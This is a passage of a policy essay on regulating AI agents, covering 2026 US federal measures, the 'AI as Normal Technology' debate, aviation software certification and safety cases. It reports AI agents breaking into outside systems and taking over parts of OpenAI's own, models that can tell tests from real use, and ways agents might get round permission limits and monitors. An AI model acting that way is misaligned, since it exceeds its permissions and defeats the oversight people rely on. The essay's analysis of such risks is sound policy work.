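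Since then Washington has paid more attention to models themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment. The White House denied that this was oversight of AI models and, in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, called such oversight overreach. Leading companies agreed to the framework in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is effectively a licensing system. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't easily judge whether a company could refuse and still release its model on time.

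Congress has considered going further. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a power to block unsafe releases. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

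On the same day, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise covers an agent's behaviour in any sector, a notable addition for an administration that had asked Congress to leave AI to sector regulators.

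### An agent that belongs to no sector

Suppose the office agent, while chasing an unpaid invoice, finds a password, logs into a supplier's computers and deletes some files. Suppose also that a laboratory's unreleased agent does the same to a stranger's computers during a test. Which regulator was responsible for preventing each incident?

The FDA had no authority over either agent, because neither is a medical device. It regulates some development work, including clinical trials, but only for medical products. Bank supervisors could question a bank that owned the office agent, but not an ordinary software company or a laboratory. In Britain, the data-protection regulator covers all sectors and could act if the files held personal data. If they held engineering drawings, it is unclear which regulator would be in charge.

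Colorado's act excludes the laboratory case through its definition of "developer." The term does not cover anyone who builds and uses a system solely for research, as long as the research involves no consequential decisions, or anyone who builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to others for such decisions. The act does not cover the office agent either, because wiping a supplier's files is not a consequential decision about a consumer. The signatories of the federal accord have made a relevant promise, but the accord is voluntary.

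### How far general law fills the gap

Defenders of regulation by use reply that general laws still apply where no sector's rules do. Hacking is a crime whatever tool the hacker uses, and anyone who carelessly damages another person's property may have to pay for it. Colorado's act expressly leaves existing remedies in place, including product liability, and complying with the act is no defence to breaking another law.

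Criminal law handles the office case well if the agent's owner told it to break in, because the owner has then committed an offence. But the main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act require the defendant to know that the access or act was unauthorised, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. A developer whose agent breaks in unprompted will usually lack that knowledge or intent, at least until someone at the company notices and lets the agent carry on. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent itself because it is not a legal person.

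Negligence law is more promising. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. None of this depends on the sector or on a sale, so a laboratory could be liable for an agent that escaped during testing. But a failure to take reasonable care is hard to prove where no regulator has set a standard for agents, because the two sides must argue about what reasonable care would have been. A victim's lawyer might now point to the promises in the September accord. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

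The White House's recommendations would narrow this route by stopping states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would protect a developer whose customer ordered the break-in. It is less clear whether the developer would be protected if the customer gave an innocent instruction and the agent chose the unlawful method, because there may then be no unlawful conduct by a third party.

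Some legislators evidently think existing law is too weak. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's October 2026 draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. Courts may soon provide better evidence of whether existing law is too weak, since California sued OpenAI in November over a break-in by its agents.

For now, the defenders' reply holds reasonably well when the harm is limited and the victim can trace it to a company with the money to pay. It is much weaker for a severe loss of control, where a court's judgment would come too late to stop the agent. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care beforehand, but it barely grows once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest. American Banker cites research by MIT and the reinsurance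 broker Gallagher Re that found significant gaps in standard policies for generative AI.

Supporters of sector rules could accept a narrow exception for loss-of-control risk and keep the rest of their case. A duty of care on developers of the most capable models, like the one the Senate negotiators discussed, would still leave tumour software to the FDA and lending to bank supervisors. California's SB 53 already places some duties on frontier developers, though a federal ban on state regulation of AI development would put that law at risk.

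## The view that AI is a normal technology

A legislature could leave AI to sector regulators and still make an exception for loss of control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

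They argued against the view that AI may soon become a superintelligence, highly autonomous and far more capable than any human. The best-known version of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the same month.

The word "normal" has misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they never meant "harmless" or "predictable". Cars and social media changed society in ways nobody foresaw, and chatbots have already surprised most observers by apparently feeding some users' delusions. They would have preferred to call the essay "AI as Technology", but feared that this title wouldn't convey their objection to treating AI as an exception.

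### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Someone first has to turn a new model into a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten it. By August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

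Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation slows adoption too, and they cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the AI Act's high-risk rules as examples. The EU has since postponed those rules, so the AI Act slows adoption less than they assumed.

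Their most important claim for loss of control, made in the guide, is that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Governments can therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow and concentrate on how people use them. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

### Control without alignment

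The essay distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though their biology has hardly changed. By the same reasoning, a highly intelligent AI system with no access to anything has little power, and people decide how much access to give it.

Aligning a system, so that it tries to do what people want, is therefore only one way to keep it safe. *AI as Normal Technology* also lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The office agent might be allowed to prepare payments but need approval to send more than €500. A circuit breaker might freeze its bank access if it tried to pay ten new suppliers in an hour.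 Both limits would work even if the agent had learned the wrong goal, provided it couldn't get round them.

This is ordinary safety engineering applied to a system that acts on its own. It would supply the list of permissions that the AI Act lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. They are also confident that such control will succeed, and write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

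### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on markets and regulators to punish the carelessness that leads to accidents. The self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and poor safety contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving project. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may race each other at the expense of safety, but think these races happen within particular sectors and that sector regulators should deal with them. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

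The Cruise example supports a narrower conclusion than "AI as Normal Technology" draws from it. Cruise suffered because a regulator could take away its permission to operate, whereas an AI laboratory generally needs no licence to train an agent.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adapt. The risk depends on whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well prepared the defenders are.

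Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment with the most scepticism. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns the world's resources into paperclips. They reply that a system that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions, because it would first have to prove itself on less critical work. They regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem that developers should tackle before and after release.

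That reply works well for an AI that simply misunderstands its instructions, but less well for one that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Bengio and colleagues report that some models can. The essay itself gives reasons to distrust testing. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated. An agent that behaves well on small tasks may still behave badly once it has more to gain from doing so.

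### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare estimates of the chance of an asteroid strike and of nuclear war. When astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, the uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and better measurements later resolved it. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

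Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that of an asteroid strike, where further observation can show whether the danger is real. The argument for catastrophic misalignment rests on assumptions about how AI systems work, and researchers can check whether those assumptions hold for real systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think reducing uncertainty should be a major aim of policy. They also think that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because such measures concentrate control over it in a few hands. Preventing that concentration often means making powerful AI more widely available.

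Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, denies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, that policymakers can label some risks speculative and then give them low priority. He has a point, because astronomers can predict roughly when they will know an asteroid's path, but AI researchers have no comparable timetable, and developers keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The distinction between speculative and other risks is a good reason to fund research, but governments can't use it to decide how much precaution to take while they wait for the results.

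### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whether or not the risk is real. They call this approach resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The main alternative is non-proliferation, which means preventing most people from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

They developed the argument in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling some products.

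Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a rule is by asking whether it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, whether it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rank voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and call American export controls on chips a modest intervention. Licences for models and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be much more extreme.

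"AI as Normal Technology" argues that non-proliferation won't hold in practice. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to preserve even this short lead would have to keep tightening its rules, and one discovery that made training cheaper could make them ineffective. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

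Resilience means spreading defences across society. Governments could pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, using AI where it helps. To guard against biological weapons, they could require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Criminals could use those programs too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

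Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that relying on resilience will involve some harm. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. The two also concede that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires, and that its record so far is "underwhelming".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, objects that attackers may be ahead at first, even if defence wins eventually. A society can recover from losing popular shops for a week, but not from a permanent loss of control.

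Resilience can still make such an outcome less likely. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is harder for either a criminal or an escaped AI agent to break into. But this protection works only as long as the defences are strong enough to stop the agent, and the critics doubt that they would stop a superintelligence.

### The dispute with the authors of *AI 2027*

Much of the argument between the two camps is about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood the claim. They count tools and teamwork as part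 of human ability, and think that elections, unlike chess, contain uncertainty that no amount of computing can remove.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be false. Only the prediction about persuasion bears on control, because people set an agent's permissions, and an agent that could persuade them to relax those limits could get around them.

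The Substack version of the same essay rejects the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs, though it leaves room for agreement on policy. The two camps have found a good deal of agreement. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

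The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would broadly remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" is developed, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived within a decade, though they didn't expect this.

All of them accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will probably remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations fail to detect. They concluded that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. No current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

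The remaining disagreement is about whether controls other than alignment will keep working as AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls will keep helping to manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but predicts that the controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The dispute is much narrower than the two titles suggest. The statement also weakens the essay's reply about paperclips, because a probation period is less reassuring if evaluations often miss misalignment.

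### How the view has changed

The 2025 essay only briefly covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the guide, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside its technical design. They thought researchers were nowhere near achieving self-improvement. But they admitted, in a passage that the joint statement quotes, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely.

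By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating self-improvement as a subject for research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a non-profit laboratory called STABL that will measure progress towards it, among other things. They call advanced AI "transformative", expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change".

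Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which they say includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other wants to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform those institutions, for example by asking whether regulators could make drug trials faster without making them less safe.

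The change is partly in emphasis, since the original essay already compared AI to electricity. Kapoor and colleagues still think the pace of social change will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

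According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Users and critics may well disagree about whether today's agents meet that description.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents in training and testing at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and later took over part of OpenAI's own systems, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have commented on these events, and the four theses that open *The missing quadrant* don't mention them.

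The incidents most weaken the claim that risks arise at deployment, because these agents harmed an outside company even though no customer had bought them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a task on a live computer network counts as deployment. Their claim would then fit the incidents, but the stage they want governments to watch would include laboratories' internal work.

The incidents also weaken the argument that a system must earn trust before it gains access to anything important, because these agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. Controlling AI by means other than alignment requires limits that hold when an agent tries to get past them, and OpenAI's limits did not hold.

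Whether this refutes the claim that control is fairly easy depends on why the limits failed. Patel describes a rather mundane beginning, in which OpenAI trained a model to be extremely persistent, then accidentally gave it tasks that seemed to require internet access it didn't have. A defender of the normal view could plausibly call this poor engineering, which better engineering would fix. But OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced AI companies. If control is easy in principle and such a company still fails at it, regulators can't assume that others will manage it without being prompted.

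The incidents don't affect other parts of the thesis. They are not evidence of how quickly hospitals or banks will adopt AI, or of whether it can beat expert forecasters, and they don't show that superintelligence is possible. They do fit the joint statement's warning about undetected misalignment rather well.

It is harder to judge how the OpenAI incidents bear on the "speculative" label. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who wants a global agreement to slow AI down, described a case in which agents had sought internet access and suggested that they might next seize energy or computing power. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he said. The OpenAI incidents are the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, because they test an assumption behind the argument for catastrophic risk. Agents do sometimes break through limits to get something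 useful for a task. It is unknown whether more capable agents would do so with effects too large for people to reverse.

### Which safeguards the view supports

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is compatible with quite a lot of regulation. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. On loss of control, the joint statement calls for laws that would require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. It also supports stronger protection for whistleblowers and quick public release of information about safety incidents.

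According to the statement, independent auditors should examine systems during training as well as at the end of it. This goes further than the claim about deployment would suggest, because if all the risk arose when people used AI, there would be little reason to audit systems in the laboratory beforehand.

Monitoring follows directly from the view, and so does defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure isn't catastrophic. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. It is less clear whether the view supports liability, because the joint statement doesn't mention it. But making a developer pay for damage done by its own agent would fit the principle that burdens should fall on whoever is responsible for the harm.

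People who see AI as a normal technology most clearly oppose licences for models and government approval of each release. A legal ceiling on capabilities would face the same objections, because other developers could soon exceed it and the government would have to keep extending its powers to enforce it.

These objections are strongest for misuse, where a licence burdens a company because a stranger might abuse its product. They are weaker for loss of control, because the company that trains and runs an escaped agent is much closer to the harm than a toolmaker whose customer commits a crime. If a legislature required laboratories to contain their unreleased agents and report any escape, the law would hardly be extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria. It would address a harm demonstrated by the events of 2026, bind the companies responsible, and have gone through normal lawmaking.

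## Aircraft certification as a precedent

Ordinary safety engineering has its best record in aviation. Autopilots have flown passengers for decades, and some airliners can land automatically in fog. Aviation authorities must approve these functions before airlines may use them, so they have had to decide how much a machine may do while the pilot only watches.

### How rare a failure has to be

An engineer who wants approval for an aircraft system starts by listing its functions. For each one, the engineer works out what would happen if it stopped, gave a wrong output or came on at the wrong time, and assigns the result to one of five hazard classes. These range from catastrophic, for a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, to no safety effect, for a failure such as a dead reading light. The EU's rule for large aeroplanes, CS-25.1309, and its American counterpart, 14 CFR 25.1309,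 require worse failures to be rarer. Official guidance limits each catastrophic failure to about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause one.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design could have at most one accident caused by faulty systems per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours.

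Suppose a tester wants to show by experiment that a system meets this limit. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/r. At one failure in a billion hours, the test takes three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a thousand.

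| Hazard class | Highest failure rate per flight hour | Software level | Test hours without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none |

### Two ways round the arithmetic that fail

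Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for a faster way to measure the reliability of life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none. One method they considered was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed, and on fewer than one in a thousand with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for an airliner, and finding the last of them would still take some 340,000 years.

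The other candidate was redundancy. Three computers that vote on each output can be far more reliable than any one of them, provided they fail independently. That is a fair assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies. But software bugs come from human reasoning, and different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

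Testing may not reveal joint failures either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. A company that uses one AI model to monitor another should worry about this, since models trained on much the same text may well share blind spots.

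Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Regulators could accept a lower standard that testers can check, or give up on proving the required reliability by experiment. Aviation regulators had already chosen the second.

### Certifying the process instead

The current standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The hazard class of a function determines the level of its software, which in turn determines how rigorously a company must develop and check it. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. Developers trace each requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements, so that no code lacks a purpose. At Level A, someone other than the author must check much of the work, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

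Nobody has to estimate a failure rate for the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

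Nobody has shown in advance that a new piece of Level A software will fail less than once in a billion hours. The case for the certification method rests on engineering judgement and the good record of airliners. That record is real evidence, but it comes from software whose behaviour people specified in advance and then kept fixed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

This scheme depends on correct hazard classes, and Boeing got one wrong on the 737 MAX. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it tend to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Fortune (2020) reported that the aim was to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as its predecessor.

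MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

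Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the ban on single faults applies to catastrophic failures. The rating depended on how quickly the pilot responded. Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing used the simulator tests to help justify its rating.

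Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal reports, according to CBS News, but never told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules did not require it to. In 2016 an engineer asked about repeated MCAS activations, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020).

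The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's employees, which critics quoted by Good Morning America called a conflict of interest. Even so, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, noted that people had died despite that compliance.

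Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required MCAS to use two sensors, as KSL's *US House report* noted. Boeing also changed the software so that one false reading would no longer activate MCAS repeatedly, and pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input. The act also gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and required the agency to review its assumptions about how pilots respond.

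MCAS did what its designers specified, but it acted on a false sensor reading. It had no goal of its own and had not learned from data. Certification failed because people misjudged how quickly pilots would respond and because the manufacturer withheld unfavorable information. Regulators of AI agents will face both problems before they have to deal with misaligned goals.

The pilot is still an important part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA found that a navigation software fault on the 737 MAX posed no risk because pilots "retain full control". That may well be right for a navigation fault, but someone should test such assumptions by timing how long pilots take to respond.

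### Software that learned its job

DO-178C works best when people have written down what the software should do at every level of detail. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from training data and stores it in thousands or more numerical weights. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), engineers cannot trace those weights back to requirements and may be unable to identify the ways in which the network could misbehave. Tests of the code's structure also lose their value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

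The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the network, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft. This brings back the calculation of testing hours that DO-178C lets companies avoid. One machine takes about four months to run 3,000 hours of tests, and a hundred machines could run 300,000 hours in the same time. Testing to Level B would take those hundred machines 34 years.

Both authorities have started at the lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not at first accept learned components at Levels A and B. EASA also limits applicants to supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answer, and requires them to train the network before it goes into service. An international committee drafting a joint standard planned to limit the first edition to Levels C and D.

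The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It was classed as Level D because the pilot could ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed that such evidence could show compliance. The FAA also worries that the committee's draft concentrates on how a company develops a network rather than on how the finished network performs. This emphasis on performance is a change for a field that certifies software largely by its development process.

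Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the position of EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, that continuous learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and regards learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations. Learning AI is hard to certify because nobody can examine every version of a system that changes in flight. Developers may retrain a fixed network on the ground, but each new version must go through safety assurance. An office agent that keeps notes between tasks would fit this rule badly, because its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

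### EASA's levels and the rules to come

EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, and Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 covers automated operations with little or no real-time human intervention.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules, which would carry the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law. They set general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

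EASA (2026) has extended its draft technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The draft, which was open for comment until August, explores operations where the human user is remote or absent, so European regulators are at least thinking about aircraft functions that nobody is in a position to take over.

The FAA adds a plain statement of the tool framing: "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because calling it a colleague blurs who is responsible. The designer is responsible for the system unless the law provides otherwise. This is sensible for any agent, however capable. The FAA also expects pilots to understand a system's modes and malfunctions, which is much harder to ask of people supervising a general-purpose agent.

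### What an AI regulator could borrow

Hazard analysis would be a better way to classify the office agent than relying on its seller's brochure. The company would list what the agent can reach, such as the bank account and the mail server, and work out the worst result of each going wrong. Applied strictly, this method would put an agent whose escape could kill people in the catastrophic class, where EASA does not yet accept learned components.

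Independent checking and the duty to report can also be applied to AI. The 737 MAX case shows that having another employee of the same company do the checking is not enough. An AI laboratory could be required to disclose a troubling test result before releasing a model, much as American aircraft makers must now disclose safety-critical information.

The list of functions is harder to adapt to AI agents. MCAS could only move the tail, and engineers could work out every consequence of it doing so at the wrong time. An agent that writes and runs code can acquire functions that nobody listed. Engineers also know roughly how often a sensor sticks, drifts or goes dead, but they have no comparable record of how often an agent ignores an order to stop so that it can finish its task.

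The testing arithmetic has another weakness when applied to agents, because it assumes that they fail at the same rate in tests as in service. A sensor fails just as often when an engineer is watching, but Bengio and colleagues report that some AI models can tell a test from real use. For such a model, even three billion hours without a failure might show only that it behaves well in tests. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, but people had written that deception into the code, where investigators could find it.

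### The reply from supporters of safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company sets out its claims and the evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for the weakest part of the argument. The company doesn't have to list every failure mode or trace every weight to a requirement. Supporters argue that aviation regulators never had failure statistics for the most critical software, so an AI regulator can do without them too.

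*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach at aviation's most stringent assurance level, to a learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Designers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system produces it, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is manageable for a runway system but much harder to support for a general-purpose model, because nearly everything the model can do falls outside the task at hand. Even within aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

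For general agents, supporters would argue from the worst case instead of the average. Researchers would try hard to make a model copy itself to an outside server, and if it couldn't, its failure rate in ordinary use would hardly matter. Or they would assume that the model will try to escape and test whether the surrounding controls would stop it. If a model can tell when it is being tested, these methods are more useful than more hours of routine testing. A model that hides what it can do could still mislead researchers, and they would have to redo the argument whenever the model improves or gets a new tool.

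A safety case also needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it. Britain's air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the document was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

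## Approval of automated vehicles as a precedent

Road-vehicle regulators are about to rely on safety cases for cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a vehicle that no one on board controls, a question that has rarely come up in aviation law because airliners still have pilots. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022 an amendment has let an automated driving system satisfy that requirement if it complies with technical rules and national law.

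### From helping the driver to replacing the driver

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the person isn't driving while the system is on, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to intervene quickly, at least in limited areas, according to The Star's *UN* (2024). A Level 5 car could drive anywhere. The biggest legal step is from Level 2 to Level 3, because the human stops being the driver at Level 3.

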